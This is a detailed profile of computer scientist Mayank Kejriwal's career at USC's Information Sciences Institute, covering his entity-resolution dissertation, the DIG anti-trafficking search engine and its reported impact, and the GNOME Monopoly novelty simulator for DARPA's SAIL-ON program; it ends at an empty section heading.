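# Mayank Kejriwal: career and research at the USC Information Sciences Institute

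## Posts, education and doctoral research up to 2016

Mayank Kejriwal is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), where he is a research associate professor of industrial and systems engineering and a principal scientist at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He joined ISI in 2016 after a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Most of his work concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts by representing entities as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. He also helped build Domain-specific Insight Graphs, a search system that investigators use to find sex traffickers through online advertisements.

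### Posts at USC

Kejriwal's first title at ISI seems to have carried no professorship. O'Reilly's *Mayank Kejriwal*, a speaker biography for a September 2018 conference, calls him only a research scientist. By August 2019 he was a research assistant professor, according to *ISI Spotlight* (2019), an interview with USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. In March 2021 he was also a research lead at ISI, according to USC Viterbi's *Mayank Kejriwal Recognized for Public Engagement Work* (2021). USC Information Sciences Institute's *Mayank Kejriwal*, an undated profile that includes his courses up to autumn 2023, lists him as a principal scientist and still a research assistant professor. ASU News' *Inaugural ASU–Science Prize winners use AI to help farmers, trafficking victims* (2026) calls him a research associate professor in February 2026, so he was probably promoted between 2023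 and then.

USC's pages are inconsistent about Kejriwal's titles. His entry in the USC Information Sciences Institute staff directory lists the new titles at the top and the old ones in the biography below. The university's page for journalists seeking experts, USC's *Mayank Kejriwal*, lists only the old ones.

ISI is a research institute in Marina del Rey, California. Government contracts and grants pay for most of its work, so a research professor's salary there depends largely on the projects that he and his colleagues can win. He is also not considered for tenure. A university usually pays a tenure-track professor's salary and, after several years' probation, either makes the post permanent or ends it.

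Kejriwal presented this as an attraction when USC Viterbi, his employer, interviewed him for a profile in 2019. He said that ISI researchers were not "slowed down by set tenure-track goals" and found their own funding, and that he had never before worked on anything as large as the institute's federal projects. As a doctoral student he had not been sure that he wanted an academic career. One drawback of the arrangement is that sponsors decide much of what gets studied. The 2018 biography from O'Reilly describes him as working on four programs of DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and a fifth from IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. His USC Information Sciences Institute page also lists a course on information integration that he co-taught in his first autumn, and one on text analytics every autumn from 2020 to 2023.

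### Education

Kejriwal came to the United States from India at 19 to study computer engineering at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He told USC Viterbi that a class on artificial intelligence and his undergraduate research there drew him towards the field.

He finished his PhD in computer science at Austin in May 2016. The title page of his dissertation, *Populating a Linked Data Entity Name System* (2016), lists Daniel P. Miranker as supervisor and Joydeep Ghosh, Eric Price, Raymond Mooney and Risto Miikkulainen as the other committee members. Miranker had advised him since his first semester and co-wrote most of the papers on which the thesis was based. A US National Science Foundation grant supported at least some of this work, according to the acknowledgements in *Self-contained NoSQL Resources for Cross-Domain RDF* (2016).

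Some profiles list two more degrees. In 2019 the Mensa Foundation, which had given him two awards, wrote that he held a degree from the London School of Economics and was pursuing an MBA at USC. It gave no subject or date for the London degree. ISI's directory lists only the Austin doctorate, so the London degree is supported only by the foundation's statement, and the MBA is best described as unfinished.

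### The problem: one thing, many names

The dissertation is about machine-readable data published on the web. The usual format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which expresses every fact as a triple of subject, property and object, such as (Paul Allen, co-founder of, Microsoft). Many triples together form a knowledge graph. Linked Open Data is the collection of public RDF datasets whose entries are supposed to link to entries in other datasets. It began in 2007 with 12 datasets and had grown to about 1,000 by the mid-2010s, according to Kejriwal's later lecture slides, *Entity Resolution on Web Knowledge Graphs*.

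The links between graphs did not keep up with the growth of the data. Each publisher picks its own identifiers, so Microsoft has one name in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, and another in Freebase, a graph built by volunteers. Unless somebody records that both names mean the same company, a program that reads both graphs will treat them as two companies. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person, place or thing. Kejriwal calls it instance matching in his dissertation, and researchers had been working on it under a dozen names since at least 1959.

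Kejriwal wanted the answers collected in an Entity Name System, a kind of thesaurus that lists all the identifiers for each entity. Miranker's university group needed one for a system it was building to combine data from many sources. Kejriwal gives the example of a shopping site where several sellers list the same bottle of baby oil under slightly different descriptions. The site cannot show the lowest price without first identifying these listings as the same product.

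He argued that a matcher for Linked Open Data has to meet four requirements at once:

- **Domain-independence.** It should work on restaurants as well as on genes, without tuning for either.
- **Automation.** It should not need experts to label examples by hand.
- **Scalability.** Its computing needs should grow roughly in line with the data, not with the square of it.
- **Heterogeneity.** It should cope with datasets that describe the same things differently. In his running example Microsoft is a "Firm" in one graph and a "Company" in the other, while Paul Allen is an "Entrepreneur" in one and an "Inventor" in the other.

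It is important that a matcher meet all four requirements at once, because much earlier work assumed that someone had already lined up the columns of the two datasets, which is itself a hard research problem. A system built on that assumption can report good scores and still be useless on the open web. This criticism is fair, but the claim that a matcher *must* meet all four is harder to establish, since experiments can show that one system meets them but not that every narrower system fails. A tool tuned for biomedical data may serve biologists well, so the case for all four depends on the aim of covering the whole collection.

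Kejriwal's system first matches the types in the two graphs (firms with companies, for example), then generates its own training examples and uses them to match the properties. Next it selects the pairs of entities worth comparing, compares them, and outputs "same as" links. He also wrote a version that splits the work across many machines, and ran it on rented Microsoft cloud servers with datasets of millions of entities.

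### Blocking

The narrowing-down stage is called blocking, and without it the rest of the process would take too much computation. Two datasets of 10,000 records each give 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs to compare. Suppose a quick rule sorts the records into 1,000 blocks, each holding 10 records from each dataset, and the program compares only records that share a block. Each block then gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, and the total drops by 99.9% to 100,000.

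Real blocks are never so even in size. A single block with 1,000 records from each side, which a common surname might produce, would add a million comparisons. Lost matches are a more serious problem than extra comparisons. If a typing error puts two records of the same person in different blocks, they are never compared and the match is lost.

In *A DNF Blocking Scheme Learner for Heterogeneous Datasets* (2015), Kejriwal and Miranker developed a way to learn good blocking rules for mismatched datasets. (DNF, or disjunctive normal form, means conditions joined by "or", each of which may combine several tests with "and".) One example rule puts two records in the same block if their last names share a word *or* their zip codes start with the same digit. The program files a record for Mickey Beats, zip code 77440, under both "Beats" and "7", so it shares a block with a second record for "W.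 Beats Jr." The rule also groups Susan and Samuel, two unrelated people whose zip codes start with 6. This is acceptable because the comparison stage is meant to separate them.

Two teams had shown in 2006 how to learn such rules from pairs that people had labelled as matches or non-matches. One team was Mikhail Bilenko, Beena Kamath and Raymond Mooney, and the other was Matthew Michelson and Craig Knoblock. Mooney later sat on Kejriwal's dissertation committee, and Knoblock became one of his supervisors at ISI. Both methods needed the labels and assumed that the two datasets had the same columns.

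### Training without labels

Kejriwal and Miranker instead had the program make its own labels. The program scores pairs of records by the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and takes the highest-scoring pairs as presumed matches. It then shuffles the partners, so that the first record of one pair goes with the second record of another, and treats the results as non-matches. This works because true matches are so rare that a random pair is almost certain not to be one. Kejriwal and Miranker checked sets of 50 to 10,000 shuffled pairs and found no true matches.

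The program gives each candidate rule *r* a score:

score(*r*) = (share of presumed matches that *r* puts together) − (share of presumed non-matches that *r* puts together)

A rule that catches 48 of 50 presumed matches and 1 of 50 non-matches scores 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94. The program discards rules that score below 0.9. It then picks greedily from the rest, favouring high scores, until the chosen rules catch every presumed match that any rule scoring at least 0.9 can catch.

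The presumed matches were much less accurate than the presumed non-matches. In five of the six test cases, many of the top-ranked pairs were wrong. The resulting rules still worked well, probably because blocking tolerates such errors. The program can learn that names are worth comparing even from a wrongly matched pair of libraries with similar names.

The table compares the results with those of the Bilenko team's method, which was adapted for this comparison to handle mismatched columns and trained on half of the true matches. "Kept" is the share of true matches that survive blocking, and "avoided" is the share of all possible comparisons that blocking makes unnecessary.

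| Datasets | Possible pairs | True matches | Kept, no labels | Kept, with labels | Avoided, no labels | Avoided, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 764,784 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 99.68% | 98.59% |
| Persons | 2 million | 500 | 95% | 99.6% | 86.11% | 99.96% |
| Video games (IBM, vgchartz) | 38 million | 3,933 | 100% | 99.29% | 95.47% | 99.99% |
| US libraries | 469 million | 16,789 | 98.95% | 98.19% | 99.68% | 99.98% |
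| Video games (IBM, DBpedia) | 32 million | 748 | 100% | 99.46% | 92.28% | 97.75% |
| Video games (vgchartz, DBpedia) | 335 million | 10,000 | 99.91% | 91.09% | 99.69% | 99.93% |

The paper described its method as competitive, which was true for matches kept. In the last row, it lost about 9 true matches out of 10,000, against about 890 for the method with labels. It usually did worse on comparisons avoided, and the difference is easy to miss when the percentages are so close to 100. For the libraries, avoiding 99.68% of comparisons leaves about 1.5 million pairs to compare, while avoiding 99.98% leaves about 94,000. The method therefore saved human labelling partly by using more computing time, which is often a good trade.

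The clear failure was on Persons, where the method lost 25 of the 500 matches and the one with labels lost 2. A third system in the experiment, which used the same self-made matches but hand-labelled non-matches, also kept exactly 95%, which suggests that the noisy matches caused the loss.

The set-up slightly favoured the new method, because the researchers gave it a number of presumed matches equal to half the true total, which a real user would not know. When they varied this number, they found that results levelled off at around 700 examples and that guessing too high did little harm.

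### The whole system and the award

Blocking is one stage of the full matcher. In the journal paper *An unsupervised instance matcher for schema-free RDF data*, Kejriwal and Miranker (2015) reported that the full matcher competed effectively with existing systems across ten test cases. On some of the ten cases in the dissertation, however, its best F-measure (a score that combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches found) stayed below 60%. Retraining the system on its own most confident answers raised its best score in six of the ten cases.

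In another paper from the same year, *Semi-supervised instance matching using boosted classifiers*, Kejriwal and Miranker (2015) got competitive results on six benchmarks with labels for just 2% of the data. Anyone able to label that much has less reason to do without labels altogether. But labelling even 2% of the data is a lot of work across a thousand datasets, which was the situation the dissertation addressed.

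The Semantic Web Science Association, a body for researchers who work on machine-readable web data, gave Kejriwal's dissertation its Distinguished Dissertation Award in 2017. The prize was 1,000 euros, and the judges considered originality, significance and impact, including publications. USC Viterbi reported that August that the work had led to at least eight peer-reviewed papers and a book edition. Kejriwal's profiles call the prize the "best dissertation" award, but the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute announced in July that its graduate Ilaria Tiddi had also won it that year (KMi, 2017).

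Kejriwal told USC Viterbi that his unsupervised algorithms "approached the performance of supervised systems, and in some cases, outperformed them". The blocking results support both claims. By the time of the award, ISI's search system for trafficking investigators was already using his algorithms, and the baby oil problem has more serious consequences there. Without reliable entity resolution, he said, an analyst cannot even count the victims, because the same trafficked worker may appear in the data several times.

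## Search systems for trafficking investigators and disaster response, from 2016

ISI built that search system, Domain-specific Insight Graphs (DIG), for MEMEX, a DARPA program to develop search engines for particular subjects. DARPA (2014) announced MEMEX in February 2014 and chose human trafficking as the first subject, because traffickers advertise online and figure in many military and intelligence investigations. Ordinary search engines are of little use for finding traffickers because many sex advertisements disappear within days, often before Google can index them, and advertisers disguise phone numbers to avoid keyword searches.

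MEMEX had cost $67 million by January 2017 and had 17 main contractors, as Pellerin reported in *DARPA Program Helps to Fight Human Trafficking* (2017). DIG received about $7 million from DARPA over three years, according to USC Viterbi Magazine's *Breaking the Cycle of Victimization*.

### Kejriwal's part in DIG

Pedro Szekely led the DIG project. He, Craig Knoblock and 21 co-authors described the first version in 2015, a year before Kejriwal arrived at ISI. That version offered only basic keyword search. In *An Investigative Search Engine for the Human Trafficking Domain* (2017), Kejriwal and Szekely described the third version's new features, mainly an engine that answers structured questions and a much richer interface. These additions are the part of DIG most safely credited to Kejriwal, though he shares the credit with Szekely and the 11 team members they thank. Thomas Schellenberg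 of Next Century Corporation, a contractor that also worked on DIG, co-wrote the demonstration paper, *A Semantic Search Engine For Investigating Human Trafficking*.

Kejriwal also worked on extracting facts from the advertisements. In *Information Extraction in Illicit Web Domains* (2017), he and Szekely trained extractors on only 12 to 120 labelled examples per attribute. On five real trafficking datasets, the extractors beat a standard method by more than 18% in F-measure. This work continued his dissertation's effort to reduce human labelling.

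In *AI System Built at USC Helps Investigators*, Gruet calls Kejriwal "a key architect" of DIG. That is fair for the later versions, but he did not start or lead the project.

### How DIG works

DIG starts with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk. Operators give it addresses of known escort sites and keywords such as "escort" and "incall", and it collects similar pages, sometimes hundreds of millions.

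Other programs then extract facts from the text. Phone numbers and email addresses have regular formats, so simple pattern-matching rules can find them. Extracting hair colour, eye colour and ethnicity requires a statistical model, and a public list of place names helps with locations. For a few of the largest sites, including Backpage, the team used a tool that took about ten minutes per site to set up by hand. That was impractical for the many small sites, where investigators often hope to find leads.

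The facts go into a knowledge graph, and the team limited its categories to those investigators had asked for. The graph stores each fact with an estimate of its reliability and a record of the page and program it came from. Kejriwal writes in *A Deployed Investigative AI Search Engine for Combating Human Trafficking* (2026) that the graph held more than 100 million advertisements and over two billion facts when deployed.

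DIG next looks for organisers, whom the advertisements do not name. It links any two ads that share a phone number or email address, then searches for groups among the linked ads. Kejriwal and Szekely used random walks to find these groups. Roughly, a program follows links from ad to ad at random, and the ads it tends to stay among form a group. Treating every unbroken chain of links as one group could merge thousands of advertisers into a single ring, because a website's customer-service number may appear on all of their pages.

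DIG labels each group a "vendor". Shared contact details are good evidence that ads are connected but not evidence of coercion, since two people who work together by choice may also share a phone.

DIG keeps copies of pages and images after they disappear from the web. Kejriwal told Gruet that he had expected prosecutors to want a faster search engine, and learned that they also needed "a time machine". In one case, investigators used saved ads to show that a man was still advertising a woman while she was unconscious in hospital. This helped refute his claim that she had taken part willingly.

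### Why a literal search fails

Kejriwal and Szekely give the example of an investigator who wants to find every escort who has brunette hair and uses the phone number 123-456-7890. A literal query returns only ads for which the graph holds both values. It misses ads that describe the hair as "brown" and ads whose phone number the extractor failed to read, even if the number is visible on the page. The investigator would have no way of knowing that these ads existed.

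DIG therefore runs three versions of the query and gives them equal weight:

- A strict version requires both conditions.
- An optional version gives an ad credit for each condition it meets and requires neither.
- A keyword version ignores the graph's categories and looks for "brunette" and the number anywhere in the ad's text.

The strict version excludes the "brown" ad, but the other two give it points for its phone number. The optional version gives the ad with the unread number points for hair colour, and the keyword version finds the number itself. Ads that meet both conditions still rank first. DIG also adds synonyms, and it gives extra weight to phone numbers and email addresses because they identify people much better than hair colour does. Queries on a collection of 53.7 million pages took less than 12 seconds on average.

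### The 2016 challenge

DARPA tested DIG against its rivals in a four-week challenge in 2016. Three teams from universities and industry answered 40 questions. Ten required a single fact, 16 a cluster of ads from one vendor, and 14 an aggregate, such as an average price. The teams first searched about 1.3 million pages, many of them irrelevant, and then a cleaner set of about 4,000 pages that experts had labelled by hand. The teams did not see the labels.

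DARPA scored the answers by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct answers rank near the top. In a common version of the formula, a correct answer at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. If a question has two correct answers and a system ranks them first and third, it earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. A perfect ranking would earn 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5 ÷ 1.63 = 0.92. If the two answers ranked third and seventh, the NDCG would be 0.51.

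When human judges assessed the answers, DIG averaged more than 0.6 on single facts, between 0.5 and 0.6 on clusters, and somewhat less on aggregates. It was the only system to score above zero on every type of question in both collections. Some of its errors were simple, such as missing "Asheerah" because of the spelling "Asheera", or confusing heights in inches with those in centimetres.

Kejriwal takes the NDCG score of 0.6 to mean that investigators would find most of the results usable, but NDCG does not measure the share of usable results. A system that always ranked the only correct answer second would score 0.63, even if everything else it returned was useless. DIG's lead seems to have narrowed by November 2016, when the system came first in two of four categories in a second DARPA evaluation.

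The US standards agency, NIST, then had eight investigators and prosecutors from four states try DIG and a commercial rival. DIG scored higher on average on a standard usability questionnaire. The difference may have been due to chance, since there were only eight participants. Kejriwal and Szekely had not finished testing for this when they published.

### From risk scores to search

The developers had at first expected DIG to find suspects by itself, by scoring each group of ads for trafficking risk. Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues (2017) explain in *Always Lurking* why this was hard to do well. Police partners supplied ads from known or suspected trafficking cases, and the researchers drew other ads largely at random for comparison. But the police cases came from a few regions, so a model trained on these data could learn to recognise the regions and still appear to be detecting trafficking.

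A model could also treat the choice of website as a sign of trafficking, because 57% of the labelled ads from Backpage came from the trafficking cases, compared with 50% of those from other sites. The researchers' remedy was to draw more comparison ads that matched the trafficking cases on such features, and to prefer models whose workings people could inspect.

Police officers instead asked for specific clues, such as movement between cities, that they could weigh for themselves. They told the developers that they already had plenty of leads and that investigating them was the hard part. Hundman and colleagues wrote that the clues were being added to DIG, but Kejriwal wrote in 2026 that the deployed system did not include them. Leaving them out was probably for the best, because a false accusation by a machine could do a lot of harm, and an investigator who searches for a phone number at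 least has some reason to do so.

### When agencies used DIG

DIG reached more than 200 state and local agencies, free of charge, through the Human Trafficking Response Unit of the Manhattan district attorney's office. The dates are less clear. The table includes statements from a June 2018 IEEE Computer Society interview with Kejriwal and from a 2019 project report, Szekely and Kejriwal's *Domain-Specific Insight Graphs*.

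| Date of statement | Source | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Pellerin | More than 33 agencies use MEMEX tools |
| 2017 | Kejriwal and Szekely | Over 200 US agencies use DIG, and its transfer to the Manhattan office is under way |
| June 2018 | IEEE Computer Society | The transfer of MEMEX tools began in late 2017, and police still use parts of DIG |
| 2019 | Szekely and Kejriwal | Police use of DIG is in the past tense |
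| 2026 | Kejriwal | Distribution began in 2018; agencies used DIG for over five years before COVID; hundreds use it now |

The claims in the last row conflict, because a start in 2018 leaves only about two years before the pandemic. Five years would mean a start at the beginning of 2015, when DIG was still new. Most likely, agencies used early versions during MEMEX and the Manhattan office took over distribution around 2018.

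The evidence that agencies still use DIG is weak. Kejriwal's 2026 paper says in one sentence that they do, but its abstract uses the past tense. Backpage, one of the main sources of DIG's ads, has closed. The figure of 200 is the number of agencies and doesn't show how often any of them used the system.

### Convictions and the New York figures

Kejriwal counts at least six successful prosecutions that used DIG and other MEMEX tools. Wade Shen, who ran MEMEX at DARPA, gave totals of more than 300 investigations and 18 felony convictions for the whole program, according to USC Viterbi Magazine.

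Some of the best-known cases came before Kejriwal joined. One was against Benjamin Gaston, whose victim fell from a sixth-floor window in 2012 while trying to escape. Gaston had already been sentenced to 50 years to life when Scientific American published *Human Traffickers Caught on Hidden Internet* (2015). Investigators used an early version of DIG and another MEMEX tool, TellFinder, to find more victims of Froilan Rosado, whom a New York court sentenced in September 2015. San Francisco prosecutors used MEMEX tools in a case that ended in a sentence of 97 years to life. These cases are good evidence that MEMEX was useful, but they provide little evidence about Kejriwal's additions to DIG.

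Writing about DIG in New York, Kejriwal cites the Human Trafficking Response Unit as reporting that arrests of sex workers fell substantially, while the share of cases that led to a trafficking investigation rose from less than 1% to more than 60%. The abstract on ISI's website (Kejriwal, 2026) instead describes a rise in "trafficking-related arrests", which is a different measure. Neither version gives the years or the number of cases.

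A before-and-after figure like this can't show that DIG caused the change. The share can rise without any increase in trafficking cases. For example, if 6 of 1,000 prostitution cases involve trafficking, the share is 0.6%. If police then stop arresting sex workers and only 10 cases remain, including the same 6, the share rises to 60%.

Something like this may have happened in New York. The Urban Justice Center, in *The criminalization of the sex trades in Bronx* (2023), found that prostitution-related arrests in that borough had been falling since 2010, several years before MEMEX. Kapp (2017), in *NYPD Has Rescued More Sex Trafficking Victims This Year*, quotes a deputy chief saying that the police were shifting their attention to buyers and to people who force others into prostitution. The Manhattan office also set up its trafficking unit in 2014, with its own social worker, forensic accountant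 and data engineer. To isolate the effect of DIG, researchers would need to compare places that had it with similar places that did not.

The Manhattan district attorney told Congress that in 2017 his office screened more than 6,000 arrests with MEMEX tools and used the tools in 271 trafficking investigations and six new sex trafficking indictments (Vance, 2018). Even if all 271 investigations began with those arrests, they would be less than 5% of the arrests screened, so the 60% must be a share of something else. An investigation also may not lead to a conviction. San Francisco police took nine trafficking investigations to prosecutors in 2017, and only one led to an indictment, according to the magazine Reason.

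Vance also testified that his office used MEMEX in every trafficking case. That is stronger evidence than the percentages, because prosecutors are unlikely to keep using a tool that wastes their time.

### Limits and criticism

Kejriwal acknowledges several limits. DIG's crawlers miss many sites, and its extractors make mistakes, especially when advertisers put phone numbers inside images or use slang. Accuracy is hard to measure in a real investigation because nobody has a list of the right answers. Some agencies cannot use cloud-based tools or face strict rules on evidence. The system also needs constant updating as advertisers move, and research grants rarely pay for maintenance.

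Privacy is a further concern. Christopher White, the first manager of MEMEX, told Scientific American that the tools searched only public content and nothing behind a password. This addresses concerns about hacking, but not about keeping the data permanently. An advertisement that was public for three days is now in an archive that police can search by face. Many of the people in it have never been trafficked. *FlagIt* (2017), from a related MEMEX project, described the number of trafficking ads in the data as significant but unknown. Prosecutors need old ads to prove a pattern, and nobody knows in advance which ads will matter. That justifies an archive, but keeping everything is also a reason to restrict who can search it and to record why they do.

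The other main worry is harm to sex workers. Hamsa Bastani, who studies trafficking data at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Wharton's *Researchers Build Algorithm to Fight Trafficking* that people often conflate trafficking with consensual sex work, and that sex workers are already an exploited population. ProPublica's *NYPD Cops Cash In on Sex Trade Arrests With Little Evidence* reports that under New York's anti-trafficking strategy, teams of officers went into minority neighbourhoods and made arrests based almost entirely on their own word.

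That criticism is of the police, not DIG. A tool that helped officers tell coercion from choice might reduce such arrests, and Kejriwal's New York figures would support this if DIG had caused the change. But DIG finds a willing sex worker as easily as a trafficked one, so much depends on how the police use the results. Kejriwal now argues that prosecution is not enough and that later systems should also help the organisations that look after victims.

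### Other subjects and disaster response

The team also adapted DIG to other subjects. A version called myDIG lets people build a search engine for their own field without programming. Kejriwal told the IEEE Computer Society in 2018 that DARPA had tested DIG on securities fraud, narcotics, counterfeit electronics and illegal weapons sales, among other subjects. Other DARPA and IARPA programs were funding work to extend it to causal analysis and geopolitical forecasting. The code is free for anyone to reuse.

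In a separate DARPA project, Kejriwal worked with Next Century Corporation on THOR (Text-enabled Humanitarian Operations in Real-time). THOR extracts information from social media and other online sources after a disaster, particularly in languages other than English. It then groups the messages by need and displays them for relief workers.

Kejriwal gave USC Viterbi two examples of this work in 2019, both using data that others had already collected. In the first, the researchers used tweets from just after a major earthquake in Nepal to work out where people needed rescue, food, medicine or water. The second used a DARPA dataset in Uyghur, a language of western China that few relief workers can read. ISI's language researchers were trying to build a better machine translator for Uyghur so that THOR could place the translated reports on a map and a timeline. Kejriwal spoke of what the United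 Nations could do with such a system but did not describe a relief operation that had used it.

### Foundation money and the 2026 prize

After DARPA's funding for the trafficking work ended, Kejriwal continued it with money from the Keston and Kroner family foundations. The Kroner foundation also supports the Global Trafficking Initiative, which he co-founded. It is a free online collection of research, national statistics, laws and material informed by survivors. It is meant to make up for the lack of reliable, comparable figures across countries, and is aimed more at prevention than at prosecution.

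The work has also brought him public recognition. He was a finalist for the Forbes 30 Under 30 list in 2019 and has won two Mensa Foundation awards, one for intellectual achievement, according to *Mayank Kejriwal, PhD, MSc*, a profile from GAHTS, an association of trafficking scholars. In February 2026 he received $10,000 as runner-up for the first ASU–Science Prize for Transformational Impact, which Arizona State University and the publisher of the journal *Science* award to early-career scientists, ASU News reported.

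*Science* published his prize essay, *Turning the web against sex traffickers* (2026). The short essay discusses earlier work and reports no new research results, though ISI's announcement called publication in the journal a career-defining milestone. Kejriwal writes in it that "a path to a trafficking-free world is feasible". He told Gruet that this would also take laws that encourage countries to share data, and social policies that draw on survivors' experience.

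## Testing AI on unexpected change and common sense, from 2019

In 2019 DARPA began two programs on abilities that people have and AI systems of the time mostly lacked. SAIL-ON dealt with unexpected change, and Machine Common Sense dealt with everyday knowledge. Kejriwal worked on both at ISI. In the trafficking work he had helped build a system for DARPA to test, but in these programs he mostly designed the tests.

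### SAIL-ON

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) ran from November 2019 to 2023. ISI took part with Purdue University, and DARPA initially allotted the two $1.2 million, as Baker reported in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (2020). Kejriwal was the principal investigator. ISI worked on board games. The Purdue group, whose leaders included Vaneet Aggarwal, worked on ride-sharing, where an algorithm has to cope with blocked roads and rules that differ between cities.

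In this program, novelty meant a change that breaks the assumptions an AI agent was built or trained on. Kejriwal gave Baker the example of a security system that protects an online shop from cyber-attacks. When the pandemic led people to panic-buy toilet paper, the system misclassified the surge in requests as an attack and blocked the customers.

### Why the simulator is separate from the agents

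ISI's contribution was GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments), a Monopoly simulator that can change the game without warning. Kejriwal built it with Shilpa Thomas, also of ISI, and they published the main description as *A multi-agent simulator for generating novelty in monopoly* (2021). Their companion paper, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, was not published until 2025 but describes the system as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020.

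People who design both an agent and its test can unintentionally prepare the agent for the changes they plan to test. SAIL-ON therefore separated ten teams that built agents from six that evaluated them, an arrangement that *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) calls a firewall. ISI published GNOME's code with a sample generator of rule changes for practice, but kept the generator for the real tests secret.

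The separation still relied on good faith. Trivial clues in the data, such as an unfamiliar label, can reveal that a game has changed, and the teams had to promise not to exploit them. Secrecy also makes it hard for peer reviewers to check the results, as Holder and colleagues acknowledge, but a published test would soon have stopped being a surprise.

### What GNOME changes

The simplest changes alter an attribute of something already in the game, such as a property's colour, price or rent. Others add a new class of object, such as a third kind of building besides houses and hotels. Changes of representation alter how the world is laid out, for example by scrambling the order of the squares in Monopoly. By the end of SAIL-ON, the list had grown to eight types, including changes to goals and to the behaviour of other players.

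One of the paper's examples, a change to a property's colour, would greatly change the game. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue, and a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If GNOME turns Boardwalk lime green, a colour that no other property has, whoever buys it owns a complete set and can build at once.

At standard American prices, a hotel on Boardwalk normally requires both Boardwalk and Park Place ($750), eight houses, four on each ($1,600), and a final $200, or $2,550 in all. After the change, it requires only Boardwalk ($400) and $1,000 of building. Players start with $1,500, so one who lands on Boardwalk early could build a hotel almost immediately and charge $2,000 to anyone who stops there. An agent that has learned to get both blue properties first would waste money, and it might also miss the chance to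 build on Park Place without owning Boardwalk. If GNOME turned both properties lime green, the best strategy would stay the same.

Extra dice have a subtler effect. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk on the next roll, by rolling two ones. With three dice, the lowest roll is three, so the chance is zero, and sets of neighbouring properties earn less.

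In the demonstration, visitors could also turn every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Often two players each got one of those two properties and refused to sell it, so everyone kept collecting $200 a lap and the game never ended. None of ISI's own demonstration agents, including one trained partly by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), could adapt to such changes.

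### How the scoring works

An outside agent plays a series of games against three of ISI's agents, which follow fixed strategies. In the paper's example, the series has 40 games and the change takes effect in game 10. The agent has no advance information about when the change will come, and neither do its developers. ISI used about 45 to 50 different changes and ran several series for each, because luck plays a large part in Monopoly.

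The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed. A signal before game 10 is a false alarm. After that, the fewer games it takes, the better. The evaluators also compare its results with those of a baseline agent that has no means of adapting. Holder and colleagues give the two main measures used across SAIL-ON:

reaction = (agent's performance after the change) ÷ (baseline's performance before it)

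improvement = (agent's performance after) ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline wins 40% of its games before the change and 20% after it, while the agent wins 30% after it. The agent's reaction score is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, meaning that it wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. Its improvement score is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6, and a score above 0.5 means the agent outperformed the baseline. The evaluators calculate the improvement score again for the last 10% of games, when a slow learner has had time to catch up.

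An agent can score well on these measures through skill that has little to do with adapting. One that wins half its games both before and after the change, and never detects it, would score 1.25 and 0.71. SAIL-ON's organisers found such agents, which coped because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed. That may be just as good for a practical user, but it is less helpful to a program meant to develop a science of novelty.

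### How the outside agents did

The best-documented entry came from Arizona State University and Tufts University. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) described an agent that avoids complete plans, because a roll of the dice would soon upset them, and revises its strategy during the game. They reported that it did best on most measures in SAIL-ON's latest independent evaluation. It may have had few competitors, since Kejriwal and Thomas mention only three teams that had been evaluated with GNOME by about the end of 2020. Two of those did not use reinforcement learning, then the most celebrated way to train game-playing programs.

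Two years later, Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023), from the same universities, reported in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* that their agent had high rates of detection and adaptation in Monopoly tests by outside evaluators. The changes included new rules and new limits on what the agent could do. The agent represents the game in logical statements, so when something unexpected happens, it can identify which statement is no longer true.

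Other researchers used Monopoly too. Charles River Analytics, a contractor, built Coltrane, which looks for the smallest change to its model of the game that would explain its observations. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) tested whether a knowledge graph could help a reinforcement learner adapt with less retraining. In one example, the price of half the properties rises five- to tenfold, which would quickly bankrupt an agent that kept buying as before.

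DARPA had wanted agents to detect a change, describe it and then adapt. But Holder and colleagues write in their overview of the program that adapting well did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that describing the change did not help much either. They also found no reliable way to predict how hard a task would be, a problem Kejriwal had worked on with members of other teams in 2022. Because a DARPA official and the leader of the Coltrane work co-wrote the overview, its praise for the program is not independent, and its unflattering findings are more believable.

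### The 2020 remark on general AI

Kejriwal told Baker in July 2020 that "There is no general AI, something that can adapt to novel situations." He said an AI had to be retrained for any change it was not equipped for. This was a reasonable description of AlphaZero, the program he had in mind. It plays chess and Go better than any human, but only by the rules it was trained on.

This claim is now out of date. Within a year, agents in SAIL-ON were adjusting to unannounced rule changes during play. Large language models, which learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text, have since weakened the claim much further. A user can explain a new Monopoly rule to one in a sentence and ask for a better strategy, without retraining the model.

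Explaining the rule skips part of SAIL-ON's test, in which the agent had to notice the change for itself. In July 2025, Holder and colleagues still called open-world AI one of the field's most significant challenges. They cite a study in which people outperformed AI agents on novel physics puzzles in an imitation of Angry Birds. But most of the agents they discuss come from a program that ended in 2023, so those agents' results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

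### Machine Common Sense and MOWGLI

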